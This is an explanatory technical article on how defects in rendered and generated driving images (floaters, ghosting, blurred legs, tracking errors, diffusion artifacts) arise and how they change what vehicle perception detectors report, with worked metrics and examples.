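# How errors in generated and rendered images propagate into perception models

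## Synthetic images in driving systems and the models that read them

A synthetic driving image is a picture of a road scene that software produces using a hand-built 3D model of a street, a reconstruction fitted to real photographs, or a neural network that generates video. Developers of automated vehicles use these images to train and test perception models, the networks that turn camera images into objects, classes, positions or maps. The images differ from what a camera would have recorded. For example, a pedestrian's legs may blur into the pavement, or a speed limit sign may lose a digit. Such defects, called artifacts, come from the way the image was produced and have no counterpart in the scene.

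Developers accept these defects because the alternatives are slow and dangerous. Yang Ze, who heads the world model team at the Chinese company Baidu, says each new version of its driving model needs more than 700,000 km of road testing, according to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026). Road tests also can't safely stage events such as a child running into the road. Replaying old recordings is cheap, but Baidu's Wang Liang says in the same article that if the new software changes lanes a second earlier than the recorded car did, the surrounding traffic still follows its old paths and the scene stops making sense. The cameras also filmed the street only from where the recorded car went, so a car that steers elsewhere needs images that were never recorded. Closed-loop tests, in which the driving system's actions change the next images it receives, therefore depend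 on a way to make those images.

### Four ways to make the picture

Game engines are the oldest of the four. Artists build meshes for cars, people and buildings and paint textures onto them, and the engine computes how light falls on the scene. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, works this way. The engine stores the exact position of every object, so labels need no manual annotation and match the geometry perfectly. However, the assets have to be made by hand. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this laborious work with methods that build the scene from sensor data.

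Those methods go under the name of neural rendering. A car drives down a street once with its cameras running, and an optimisation procedure fits a representation of the street to the recording. In a neural radiance field, or NeRF, the representation is a learned function. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction; its output is a colour and a density, which is roughly how strongly that point blocks light. To colour one pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera into the scene, evaluates the function at many points along it, and adds up the results from front to back:

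pixel colour = Σ Tᵢ · αᵢ · cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour at the i-th point, αᵢ is the share of light that the point blocks, and Tᵢ is the share that gets past everything in front of that point. Training compares rendered pixels with photographed ones and adjusts the function until they nearly match.

3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) stores the street as many coloured, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, a shape and an opacity. The renderer projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by depth and blends them with the same sum, with each blob replacing a sample point. It is usually much faster because it does not evaluate a large network at every step of every ray.

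Both methods depend on what the cameras filmed. An interpolated view, from between recorded camera positions, shows surfaces that several photographs cover. An extrapolated view, such as one from the next lane, can include the far side of a parked van, which the recording may barely show or not show at all. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) credits NeRF and 3DGS with consistent geometry and control over individual objects, and lists expensive training and trouble with rapid motion as drawbacks.

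A driving world model is a generative model that produces driving video from conditions such as a layout, past frames or the car's actions, so nobody needs to have filmed the street. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one that starts from a single image of the scene. The model then receives a text prompt for weather and lighting, a cache of what it has already generated, and a schematic drawing of the current simulator state, with lines for lanes and shaded cuboids for road users. At each step the driving system chooses an action, the simulator updates the drawing, and the model turns the drawing into the next few camera frames. The single-camera version generates 68 frames per second at 704 × 1280 pixels on one high-end processor, which is fast enough for a driving system to steer within the generated scene.

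The simulator records a pedestrian wherever there is a pedestrian cuboid, even if the generated pixels there don't resemble a pedestrian. The generative model lacks the shared geometry that guarantees a match between label and image in a game engine. A test that scores a detector against the cuboids therefore assumes that the generator drew what they specify.

### Where synthetic images meet a perception model

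The most obvious use of synthetic images is as test input. Engineers take a detector trained on real photographs, run it on rendered ones, and hope it behaves as it would on the road. Any change in performance is the real-to-simulation gap. Lindström's group expresses it as a relative drop, so a detector that scores 0.40 on real images and 0.30 on renderings of the same views has a gap of 25%. They note that this gap has received far less attention than the simulation-to-real gap, the change in performance when a model trained on synthetic images runs on real ones.

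When a perception model is trained on synthetic images and then used on camera images, the loss in performance is called the simulation-to-real gap. It typically occurs because the model has learned to rely on a pattern found only in the synthetic images, such as a rendering flaw that always surrounds inserted pedestrians. Many training sets mix real and synthetic images, and a model trained on such a set can have a gap in each direction, from synthetic to real and from real to synthetic.

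Synthetic pixels can also enter a detector's input at run time, in the car. A network placed between the camera and the detector may brighten a night frame, remove rain, or translate the image into a style closer to the detector's training data, replacing some pixels of a real scene with generated ones. If the detector learned from unprocessed camera images, it now faces the real-to-simulation gap in traffic rather than in a test. If it learned from synthetic images, translating the camera feed towards their style is an attempt to narrow the simulation-to-real gap. In either case, if the network smooths away a distant pedestrian, the detector receives an image without that person.

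### What a detector outputs, and how researchers score it

A detector outputs a list of detections, each with a box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1. In a 2D detector the box is a rectangle in the image, while in a 3D detector it is a cuboid with a position in metres, a size, a heading and often a speed. The score ranks detections by confidence, but it may not be a well-calibrated probability. Downstream software ignores detections that score below some threshold. A classifier only assigns a class to an image or crop that a person or another program has already selected, which is a common arrangement for traffic signs.

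To score the list, researchers match its boxes to labelled objects. Precision is the share of output boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose a set of frames contains ten pedestrians:

| Images | Score threshold | Boxes output | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Real | 0.3 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
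| Rendered | 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Lowering the threshold on the real images finds two more pedestrians and adds two more false alarms. Varying the threshold across its whole range traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under that curve is the average precision for one class. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP). Most 2D benchmarks count a detection as a match if its box overlaps the labelled box by a minimum amount. nuScenes, a public driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, instead uses the distance between object centres on the ground, and averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Its ten detection classes include pedestrians but no traffic signs, so most results on signs come from other datasets and use other metrics.

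The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds a measure of how good the correct boxes are:

NDS = ½ · mAP + ⅒ · Σ (1 − min(1, error))

The sum runs over the average errors in position, size, heading, speed, and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is standing or moving. Only matched objects count toward these five terms, so NDS can understate a loss of detections. If mAP halves from 0.40 to 0.20 while the five terms stay at an average of 0.6, NDS falls by only a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.40.

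Precision and recall can stay the same even when the model detects different objects. They are equal in the first and last rows of the table, but the detector could have found the four pedestrians it missed on the real images and lost four of the six it had found. The result would then have changed for eight of the ten pedestrians. Lindström and colleagues therefore also report detection agreement. They compute NDS treating the detections on real images as the correct answer, compute it again with the roles swapped, and average the two. A high value means that the model makes much the same detections, and the same mistakes, on both kinds of image.

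### Scores for the images themselves

Running detectors on everything takes labels and computing time, so developers of rendering methods usually report image-quality scores. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the simplest. It takes the mean squared difference between the pixels of two images (MSE) and puts it on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value. PSNR averages error over the whole image, so small objects barely affect it, even though one of them could be the only part of the frame that matters to a driving system. In a frame of 1600 × 900 pixels with a PSNR of 30 dB, smearing a distant pedestrian of 20 × 50 pixels so badly that each pixel is off by 30% of the full range lowers the PSNR only to about 29.7 dB.

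SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the mean brightnesses of the two windows, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, σₓᵧ is their covariance, and the two constants prevent division by very small numbers. Identical images score 1.

LPIPS and FID compare features from a neural network in place of raw pixels. For LPIPS, both images pass through a network trained on image recognition. The score is a weighted sum of the differences between their internal features, with weights tuned to match human judgements of similarity, and lower is better. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. It summarises the features of each set by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ and measures how far apart the summaries lie:

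FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, as with LPIPS. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all need a real photograph of exactly the same view, and none exists for views away from the recorded path. Lindström and colleagues observe that these are usually the views a simulation is meant to produce. FID needs no matching pairs, but when one set of images comes from the road and the other from a shifted viewpoint, the score combines the effect of the shift with that of the rendering defects. None of the four formulas includes a term for objects, so experiments are needed to find out whether any of them predicts how a detector will behave.

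### How far developers rely on such images

The robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on the road and billions in virtual worlds. Its Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to produce both camera images and lidar data (distance measurements from laser pulses). Waymo argues that reconstructions such as 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, whereas its own model stays realistic. The announcement supports this with demonstration videos but doesn't say how many of the billions of virtual miles used generated images. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the company shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

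Baidu launched a comparable system, Apollo World, on 3 November 2026. Baidu told Reuters that the system can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day and already contributes to training its robotaxis (*China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, The Straits Times). At that rate, it would take a week to generate the 700,000 km that Yang Ze gives for road-testing one software version, but a simulated kilometre may not be as useful as a real one.

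*GAIA-2* (March 2025) presents a model from the British company Wayve that generates multi-camera video of British, American and German roads for development, training and testing. Its successor, GAIA-3, followed within a year and is aimed more at testing. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claim that early studies show simulated results close to real ones and a fivefold reduction in the rate of rejected synthetic tests. The rejections suggest that some generated tests were too poor to count.

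comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device for ordinary cars, has gone furthest in training on synthetic images. In its early 2026 release note, *openpilot 0.11*, the company says its new driving model is, to its knowledge, the first robotics agent trained fully in a learned simulation and shipped to real users. The claim seems to concern the part that chooses actions. The company describes a separate vision network, which outputs lane lines and the car ahead, as "off-policy", a term that normally means learning from recorded driving. It also acknowledges that driving models trained in its older, hand-coded simulators learned to exploit artifacts.

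These are companies' statements about their own products, and they are much stronger evidence that the products are used than that they are good. There are few independent measures of quality. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model meant for safety-critical deployment.

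When a detector misses a pedestrian on a virtual street, the engineer cannot identify the cause from the test log alone, because the log shows the same missing box in every case. The detector may have a weakness that would also make it miss a real person in front of a real camera. The renderer may have drawn a smear where the legs should be, in which case the test has mostly measured the renderer. Or both may have contributed, with a slight blur causing the detector to miss a pedestrian it would otherwise have barely detected.

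## How defects arise in rendered and generated images

Most defects in reconstructed scenes begin during fitting, when an optimiser has to recover shape and colour from photographs that don't fully determine either. Such an error can be traced from its cause to the pixel through the blending sum that NeRF and 3DGS share.

### Wrong shapes that fit every photograph

Written out in full, the colour C of a pixel is

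C = Σ cᵢ · αᵢ · Tᵢ, where Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here i increases with distance from the camera, cᵢ is colour, αᵢ opacity and Tᵢ transmittance. The two methods obtain opacity differently. *NeRF* (2020) computes it from the density σᵢ at a sample point and the distance δᵢ to the next one, as αᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ). In *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023), each Gaussian blob has its own opacity, which fades towards the edge of its projection in the image.

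Fitting compares only the sum C with the photograph, and many combinations of colours and opacities give the same sum. Suppose a patch of wall has a brightness of 0.5, and the optimiser has left a bright but mostly transparent blob (brightness 0.9, opacity 0.2) in the empty air in front of it. The pixel still matches the photograph if the wall is assigned a brightness of 0.4, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. From a metre to the side, the blob no longer covers that patch, so the wall shows its incorrect brightness of 0.4. The blob may now be in front of, say, a pedestrian's dark coat, where it raises the brightness from 0.2 to 0.34. Researchers call such blobs floaters.

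Both methods make the problem worse by letting colour vary with the viewing direction, which they need for reflections. *NeRF++* (2020) shows that for any wrong shape, even a plain sphere, some set of direction-dependent colours reproduces all the training photographs perfectly but fails from new positions. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) gives a small example in which a single point on a false surface matches the photographs from three cameras by showing each camera a different colour.

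In practice NeRF mostly avoids such solutions. *NeRF++* attributes this to the structure of NeRF's network, which favours colours that change smoothly with direction, whereas a wrong shape needs colours that change abruptly. Replacing the colour part with a plain network made new views worse, which supports this explanation. The protection is weakest on surfaces whose real colours change sharply with direction, and the 2022 paper finds the most visible shape errors there. On a street, those surfaces would include car paint, windows and wet asphalt.

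An image score such as PSNR may change little when a shape is wrong. In *EVolSplat4D*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a renderer with separate layers for nearby and distant scenery. When they removed the training term that keeps the layers separate, the distant layer represented part of a nearby building and left the near layer partly transparent. PSNR fell only from 27.78 to 27.45 dB.

### Floaters, ghosting and blur

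More training doesn't necessarily clear floaters away. Differentiating the sum with respect to one element's opacity gives

∂C/∂αᵢ = Tᵢ · (cᵢ − Bᵢ)

where Bᵢ is the blended colour of everything behind that element. Once a floater has taken on roughly the colour of its background, the bracket is close to zero and the optimiser gets almost no signal to lower the opacity. *StableGS* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified scene, in which the colours settle too early and the opacities then stay wrong. It also reports a trade-off with sharpness. During fitting, 3DGS adds Gaussians where the image lacks detail. A more generous rule for adding them removed blur, but it put floaters into a reconstruction that had been free of them.

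Floaters tend to gather near the camera. *Pixel-GS* (2024) attributes this to areas close to the camera finishing optimisation first and then blocking the areas behind them. Uneven exposure is another cause. If a surface looks brighter in one photograph than in the next, the optimiser can account for the difference by placing a blob right in front of one camera, where it disturbs few other views. *Gaussian in the Dark* (2024) found that modelling the camera's response to light removed most of these artifacts but left a few floaters close to the lens. In driving footage, tunnel exits and oncoming headlights presumably cause many of these brightness mismatches.

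Having fewer photographs also makes reconstructions worse. In *Low-Frequency First* (2025), one 3DGS variant scored 20.74 dB with 16 training views but 17.38 dB with 8, because fewer views leave more Gaussians poorly optimised. A car that drives past once may photograph a given stretch of kerb only a few times. *TIDI-GS* (2026) still lists floaters as a significant disadvantage of the standard procedure.

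Ghosting is a displaced second copy of an object or its edges, caused by surfaces placed at the wrong depth. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways move of 1 m shifts a point 20 m away by 50 pixels and a point 10 m away by 100. If some of the Gaussians of a parked car 20 m away are placed at 10 m, they appear 50 pixels from the rest of the car after the same move. Driving straight towards the car would hardly expose the mistake, since a point dead ahead stays in the middle of the frame whatever its depth. *FreeSim* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) produces ghosting on purpose to create training data for a repair network. It shifts up to half of a scene's Gaussians sideways by as much as 0.2 m and rotates them by up to 15 degrees.

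Feed-forward reconstruction can cause ghosting in a different way. A network trained on many streets predicts the Gaussians of a new street in one pass, which takes EVolSplat4D about 1.3 seconds, whereas ordinary fitting takes minutes. Many such networks predict one Gaussian for every pixel of every input image, so a wall that appears in several images gets several layers at slightly different depths. EVolSplat4D avoids this by predicting nearby geometry from a shared 3D grid. Without the grid, its PSNR fell from 27.78 to 27.02 dB and nearby objects showed ghosts. Blur can arise when the software colours a surface by blending in photographs where something else hid it. Removing EVolSplat4D's check for hidden surfaces lowered PSNR by 0.45 dB and blurred those regions.

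All these defects grow as the virtual camera leaves the recorded path. Miao and colleagues moved it 1 m and then 3 m sideways and computed the kernel inception distance (KID), which, much like FID, compares two sets of images by their network features. On Waymo recordings, KID rose from 0.055 to 0.203 for StreetGaussian and from 0.041 to 0.158 for OmniRe, two methods that fit each street separately. Part of that increase probably reflects the change of viewpoint itself. *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing renderings with real photographs taken off the training path, and it also finds a significant drop in quality for 3DGS.

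Better cameras alone are unlikely to solve the problem. *SPVC* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) finds similar defects in Waymo, nuScenes and PandaSet, which use different camera setups, and often traces them to reconstructions with too few constraints.

### Moving actors

Everything so far assumed that the street stands still. To handle traffic, many driving renderers store the static background and each moving object separately. In the arrangement that *Unifying Appearance Codes and Bilateral Grids for Driving Scene Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes, an object has its own coordinate system, and a pose for each moment places it in the street:

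x_street(t) = R(t) · x_object + p(t)

R(t) is the object's rotation and p(t) is its position at time t. For a rigid object, x_object doesn't depend on time, so its shape can't change. That suits a car body, but a walking person's feet swing back and forth relative to the torso, and one fixed shape has to fit every phase of the stride.

Suppose a pedestrian's left shoe covers a certain spot, measured from the torso, in a third of the frames, and pavement shows there in the others. Fitting a rigid model by minimising squared error gives that spot a colour that is one third shoe and two thirds pavement. Minimising absolute error tends towards the more frequent colour, so the shoe may vanish. The head and torso hardly move within the box, so they stay fairly sharp. EVolSplat4D treats every moving object as rigid, and Miao and colleagues list blurred pedestrians among its limitations.

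Newer methods model pedestrians as shapes that can deform. *DriveSplat* (2025) tests this approach in stages on four Waymo sequences with many pedestrians. Giving each actor its own model improved the vehicles but left the people blurred. Adding a module that deforms the shape over time made the people significantly clearer. The results were comparable to those of OmniRe, which uses SMPL, a jointed template of the human body. Such a template has no obvious way to represent a pushchair or an open umbrella. The *Unifying Appearance Codes* method keeps vehicles rigid and uses a network to adjust pedestrians' Gaussians over time.

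Legs are still difficult to reconstruct. *BézierGS* (2025), which moves Gaussians along smooth curves, reconstructs the upper bodies of pedestrians accurately but can leave artifacts around the legs. It reports that a segmentation network marks these pedestrians well and concludes that perception in simulation will be correct. That conclusion seems too strong, because a network can label a blurry region "person" even when the legs are not clear enough to judge where that person is heading.

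### Errors in the tracked boxes

Even a rigid car looks wrong if its pose is wrong. During reconstruction, an inaccurate bounding box misaligns the photographs used to build the object, which doubles its edges or blurs its surface. During rendering, an inaccurate box puts the object in the wrong place, for instance with two wheels on the kerb. If the error changes from frame to frame, the object jitters.

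An error in heading moves each point in proportion to its distance from the object's centre. A heading error of 10 degrees moves a car's bumper, 2.3 m from the centre, by 0.4 m, but moves a pedestrian's shoulder by about 4 cm. For people, errors in position matter more, since an error of half a metre shifts a person by roughly their own width.

Miao and colleagues tested this on Waymo scenes by adding random errors to the boxes that a lidar detector and tracker had predicted. The values in metres and degrees are standard deviations:

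| Error added to the predicted boxes | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.78 | 0.856 | 0.102 |
| Position, 0.25 m | 27.28 | 0.836 | 0.120 |
| Position, 0.5 m | 26.76 | 0.821 | 0.125 |
| Heading, 10° | 27.52 | 0.844 | 0.114 |
| Heading, 15° | 27.31 | 0.841 | 0.117 |

They describe the method as reasonably robust. However, these scores cover the whole frame, most of which typically contains no moving vehicles. If moving vehicles filled 5% of the image and carried all the additional error, the 1.02 dB drop in the third row would mean a fall from about 27.8 to 19.8 dB within that 5%. The 5% is an assumption, but for any small share the damage to the vehicles is much greater than the table indicates.

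EVolSplat4D is robust partly because it looks up each Gaussian's colour in a window of 3 × 3 pixels, so a slightly misplaced point still gets roughly the right colour. A single pixel gave 27.45 dB, and a 5 × 5 window gave 27.56 dB, with added blur lowering its score.

A missing bounding box is probably worse than an inaccurate one. If the tracker misses an actor, the actor stays in the background model, which represents everything as static, and is likely to leave a translucent trail or disappear. One perception model's mistake then becomes an image defect in the next perception model's input.

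### Thin structures, sign faces and hidden surfaces

Wires and poles cover so few pixels that a small error in depth or camera pose moves them completely off the pixels they should cover. The optimiser can then reduce the average error by making the wire fainter or breaking it up. Fan and colleagues use power lines to show what goes wrong when a scene is rendered from viewpoints off the recorded path. Miao and colleagues report artifacts on thin structures in two earlier feed-forward methods, EDUS and DrivingForward. The grid in their own method, EVolSplat4D, has cells 10 cm wide, much thicker than a wire.

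A sign face is large enough to reconstruct, but its meaning depends on details a pixel or two wide. To save memory, Miao and colleagues shrink Waymo and PandaSet images to a quarter of their width and height. A speed limit sign 40 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide, with about 3 pixels for the width of each digit. A 3 and an 8 differ by roughly one pixel at that size, and a one-pixel misalignment between photographs may be enough to make them look the same. The red ring and round outline survive, so the sign still looks like a speed limit sign.

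Surfaces that no camera saw leave holes. EVolSplat4D adds the distant layer behind the near one:

C = C_near + (1 − O) · C_far

Here O is the total opacity of the near layer along the ray. If the near layer contains nothing on the hidden side of a van, O is zero there and distant buildings show through the van. Li and colleagues report that large sideways shifts often expose such holes, and they imitate the holes in their training data by masking random parts of the image. The distant layer is trained without measured depth, and its quality drops when the camera moves more than about 3 m.

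Inserting a vehicle into a finished scene adds another mismatch. The vehicle's hidden sides may be guesswork, its lighting may come from a different street, and a small placement error can make it float above the road.

### Lenses, weather and sensors

Lens flare is caused by light reflecting between the glass elements of a camera lens, so it moves with the camera and has no fixed position in the scene. Computer graphics usually models the camera as a pinhole, with all rays passing through one point. *State of the Art on Neural Rendering* (Tewari, Fried and colleagues, 2020) lists lens effects that more accurate models include, such as distortion, darkening towards the corners, defocus blur and reflections between lens elements. Game engines that use a plain pinhole model leave out flare unless a developer adds it. A reconstruction fitted to photographs with flare is likely to reproduce the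 flare as a glowing floater near the camera.

The water spray behind a lorry is really in the scene, but its shape keeps changing, so a static model fitted to a whole sequence would tend to average it into a thin haze over the lane. *Removing Adverse Volumetric Effects From Trained Neural Radiance Fields* (2023) covers the related problem of removing unwanted volumetric effects from a trained NeRF.

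A rendered image can also be too clean. Sensor noise differs from frame to frame, so fitting one scene to many frames averages most of the noise away. The rendered image can then be smoother than any photograph in the detector's training set.

Rolling shutter causes a subtler error. Many cameras read out an image row by row, and if this takes 20 milliseconds, a car at 15 m/s travels 0.3 m between the first row and the last. Ordinary NeRF and 3DGS treat all the rows as captured at the same instant. Fan and colleagues point out that there may be no 3D structure that fits all the distorted frames, and that the result is then slightly blurred.

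### Defects from generative models

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Conditions such as a text prompt, a road layout or earlier frames make some images more likely than others, but they do not determine every pixel. If the layout doesn't specify what is on the pavement, the model may put a person there. If the layout marks a distant pedestrian with a small cuboid, the model may draw a post or leave the spot empty. Li and colleagues report that repair networks often invent geometry when they lack camera poses, maps or object boxes. Supplying these inputs leaves less of the image unconstrained.

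*Scaling Transformer-Based Novel View Synthesis Models with Token Disentanglement and Synthetic Data* (Nair, Kaza and colleagues, 2025) identifies the initial noise and the decoder as two places where artifacts enter. The decoder turns the model's compressed internal image back into pixels, and compression leaves little information about small objects. Stable Diffusion, which FreeSim builds on, shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight, so a pedestrian of 16 × 40 pixels occupies 2 × 5 cells. The decoder has to produce the head, arms and legs from those ten cells. The same limit applies to lettering on a distant sign.

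Flicker appears when a network processes each frame separately, because it may fill in the same wall or sign slightly differently each time. Video models avoid much of this by sharing information between frames, but they tend to drift over longer clips. When *MV-Forcing* (Fiebelman, Averbuch-Elor and Benaim, 2026) extended its videos from 81 to 648 frames, the similarity between consecutive frames fell from 99.21 to 96.23 on a scale up to 100. The paper attributes the drop to small errors that compound as each block of frames builds on earlier output.

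Images generated for a car's several cameras must also agree with each other. MV-Forcing generates ordinary scenes of people and rooms, so its measurements don't apply directly to traffic, but the causes of the errors should. When a comparison method extended each camera's video independently, an image-matching program found about 127,000 matching pixels per pair of views, against 239,000 for MV-Forcing. In the comparison method's output, the legs of a man practising karate were in different positions in different views of the same moment. MV-Forcing has a milder form of this problem. When someone kicked while jumping, the number of visible legs could differ between views, because the 3D reconstruction that guides each new view had the limbs wrong. When the camera angle changed a lot, part of a sofa appeared on the floor.

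Linking views improves their agreement but also passes mistakes from one to the next. MV-Forcing generates the first view from text alone, then gives each later view the finished previous view and a rendering from a 3D reconstruction of all the earlier ones. Malformed hands in the first view also appeared in later views, while a clean first view led to clean later ones. Fiebelman and colleagues suggest using a better underlying generator to address this. Nair and colleagues describe a similar problem in a network that predicts new views directly, where noise in the input images can pass into the output because the same weights process both. NVIDIA's OmniDreams conditions each step on a cache of what it has already generated, so errors could probably spread this way in a driving simulator too.

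Consistency checks on generated data can miss copied errors. For example, two camera views that show the same three-legged pedestrian are consistent with each other. MV-Forcing's scores for agreement between views barely changed when the number of views rose from two to five, but the same would be true if all the views shared a defect.

How long a defect lasts also matters, because driving software combines detections over time and can compensate for one bad frame more easily than for fifty in a row.

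| Cause | Visible defect | Objects most affected | Persists from frame to frame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong density in empty space | Floaters | Whatever lies behind them | Yes, at a fixed place in the scene |
| Surface at the wrong depth | Ghosting, doubled edges | Parked cars, poles, kerbs | Yes, and it grows away from the recorded path |
| One rigid shape for a deforming body | Blurred or missing legs | Pedestrians, cyclists | Yes |
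| Error in a tracked box | Displaced, doubled or trembling object | Pedestrians (position), long vehicles (heading) | A constant error does; a random one changes each frame |
| Actor missing from the tracks | Translucent trail or no actor at all | Anyone the tracker missed | Usually |
| Low resolution, small misalignments | Broken lines, illegible digits | Wires, poles, sign faces | Yes |
| Surface that no camera saw | Holes, background showing through | Far sides of vehicles | Yes, while in view |
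| Flare, spray or uneven exposure in the recording | Haze or glow near the camera | Distant and dark objects | Often, for a stretch of road |
| No model of rolling shutter or sensor noise | Slight blur, overly smooth surfaces | The whole image | Yes |
| Loose conditions in a generator | Invented or omitted objects | Small, distant pedestrians and signs | Varies |
| Separate generation of each frame | Flicker | Fine texture, lettering | No |
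| Weak link between generated cameras | Different limbs or positions in each view | People in fast motion | Varies |
| Copying from an earlier generated view | The same malformed object in every view | Hands and limbs | Usually |

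## How a defect changes what a detector or classifier reports

The same blurred leg can make a detector miss one pedestrian but not another. The outcome depends on how the network turns pixels into boxes and how far each pedestrian's score was from the cut-off before the blur.

### From pixels to a tracked object

The first layers of a vision network compute features, numbers that describe small patches of the image, such as the strength of an edge. Later layers combine these features over larger patches on a coarser grid. If each grid cell represents 8 × 8 pixels, a distant pedestrian of 20 × 50 pixels covers about 2.5 × 6 cells, and a smear over the legs corrupts roughly half of them. Each cell also depends on pixels outside its own 8 × 8 block, so a floater next to the pedestrian can change the features without covering any part of the body.

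The detector uses the features to compute candidate boxes with a score for each class, and software discards those below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a defect lowers every pedestrian's score by 0.1. A person who scored 0.95 now scores 0.85 and stays in the output, but one who scored 0.55 falls to 0.45 and is discarded. The defect therefore mostly removes people who are small, distant or half-hidden, since they tend to score lower. Lindström and colleagues found that detections on rendered and real images agreed less as distance grew, which fits this account, although they point out that detection gets harder with distance anyway.

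Average precision can hide missed detections caused by lower confidence scores. It depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score falls by 0.1, the precision-recall curve stays the same (as long as the evaluation keeps the low-scoring boxes). But a car that uses a fixed score threshold would miss pedestrians whose scores fell below it.

Many detectors output several overlapping boxes for one object and then remove the duplicates. The software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, often 0.5. Overlap here means the shared area divided by the combined area. For two boxes of width w, one of them shifted sideways by s, it is

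overlap = (w − s) / (w + s)

Non-maximum suppression with a threshold of 0.5 removes the lower-scoring of two boxes when their intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.5. If an object and its ghost copy get boxes of the same size, with width w and a sideways shift of s between them, their IoU is (w − s)/(w + s), which falls below 0.5 once s exceeds a third of w. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide and 20 m away is 90 pixels wide in the image, so the ghost has to be shifted by more than 30 pixels for both boxes to survive. A pedestrian half a metre wide at the same distance is 25 pixels wide, so a shift of just over 8 pixels is enough. Detectors in the DETR family, such as PETR, learn to output one box per object and don't use non-maximum suppression, but they can still give a ghost its own box if it resembles a second car.

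Finally, a tracker links detections across frames. It typically confirms a new object only after several detections, and keeps a confirmed object through a few missed detections by predicting its motion. This corrects false and missed detections only if they are brief.

### Missed, invented, misnamed and misplaced objects

| Outcome | A rendering defect that could cause it | What the planning software receives |
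|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Legs fade into the pavement and the score drops below the threshold | No pedestrian |
| False object | A ghost or floater resembles a car | An obstacle on an empty road |
| Wrong class | A digit on a sign loses a stroke | A valid sign with the wrong limit |
| Wrong position or heading | The feet vanish, or the body faces the wrong way | A pedestrian at the wrong distance, or apparently walking the other way |

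Missing feet can make a person seem farther away than they are. On a flat road, if a person's feet appear y pixels below the horizon in an image from a camera at height h with focal length f, the person's distance is f · h / y. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, feet 50 pixels below the horizon are 30 m away. If blur makes the box end 5 pixels too high, the formula gives 33 m. A trained detector can use other cues, such as the person's apparent height, but the blur may have shortened that too.

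In tests on NeRF renderings, Lindström and colleagues infer that missing and false detections accounted for most of the drop in detection performance, because the nuScenes score NDS fell by much less than mAP. We can also use these two scores to calculate the average quality of the matched boxes, which equals 2 · NDS − mAP because mAP makes up half of NDS. For FCOS3D, a detector that works on one camera image at a time, this average fell only from 47.4 to 44.1 points, while mAP dropped by 58%.

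That split somewhat overstates how accurate the boxes remain. nuScenes counts a misclassified object, such as a cyclist detected as a pedestrian, as one missed object and one false detection. It does the same with a box more than 4 m from its object. The objects that a detector still finds in poor renderings are also presumably the easier ones, whose boxes would have been accurate anyway.

### How large a defect has to be

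A classifier assigns the class with the highest score. Call that score f₁ and the runner-up's score f₂. The gap between them on the clean image x is the margin:

M(x) = f₁(x) − f₂(x)

Let r be the defect, meaning the difference between the flawed image and the clean one at every pixel. To first order, the new margin is

M(x + r) ≈ M(x) + g · r

where g is the gradient of the margin, the rate at which it changes with each pixel value. The label flips when g · r is negative and larger in size than M(x). For a detector with a fixed threshold, the distance between an object's score and the threshold takes the place of the margin.

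The product g · r equals ‖g‖ · ‖r‖ · cos θ, so the angle θ between defect and gradient matters as much as the defect's size. An attacker who knows the network can choose a defect that points directly against the gradient, with cos θ = −1. A random defect across d pixel values is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, with |cos θ| typically about 1/√d. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so random noise typically moves the margin about 55 times less than the attacker's defect of the same size.

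For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the margin is 1 and the gradient has length 5, an aligned defect of length 0.2 is enough to flip the label. Spread over 3,072 values, that is less than one step per value on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which nobody would notice. Random noise needs a length of about 11 to flip the label, or about 50 steps per value, which is plainly visible.

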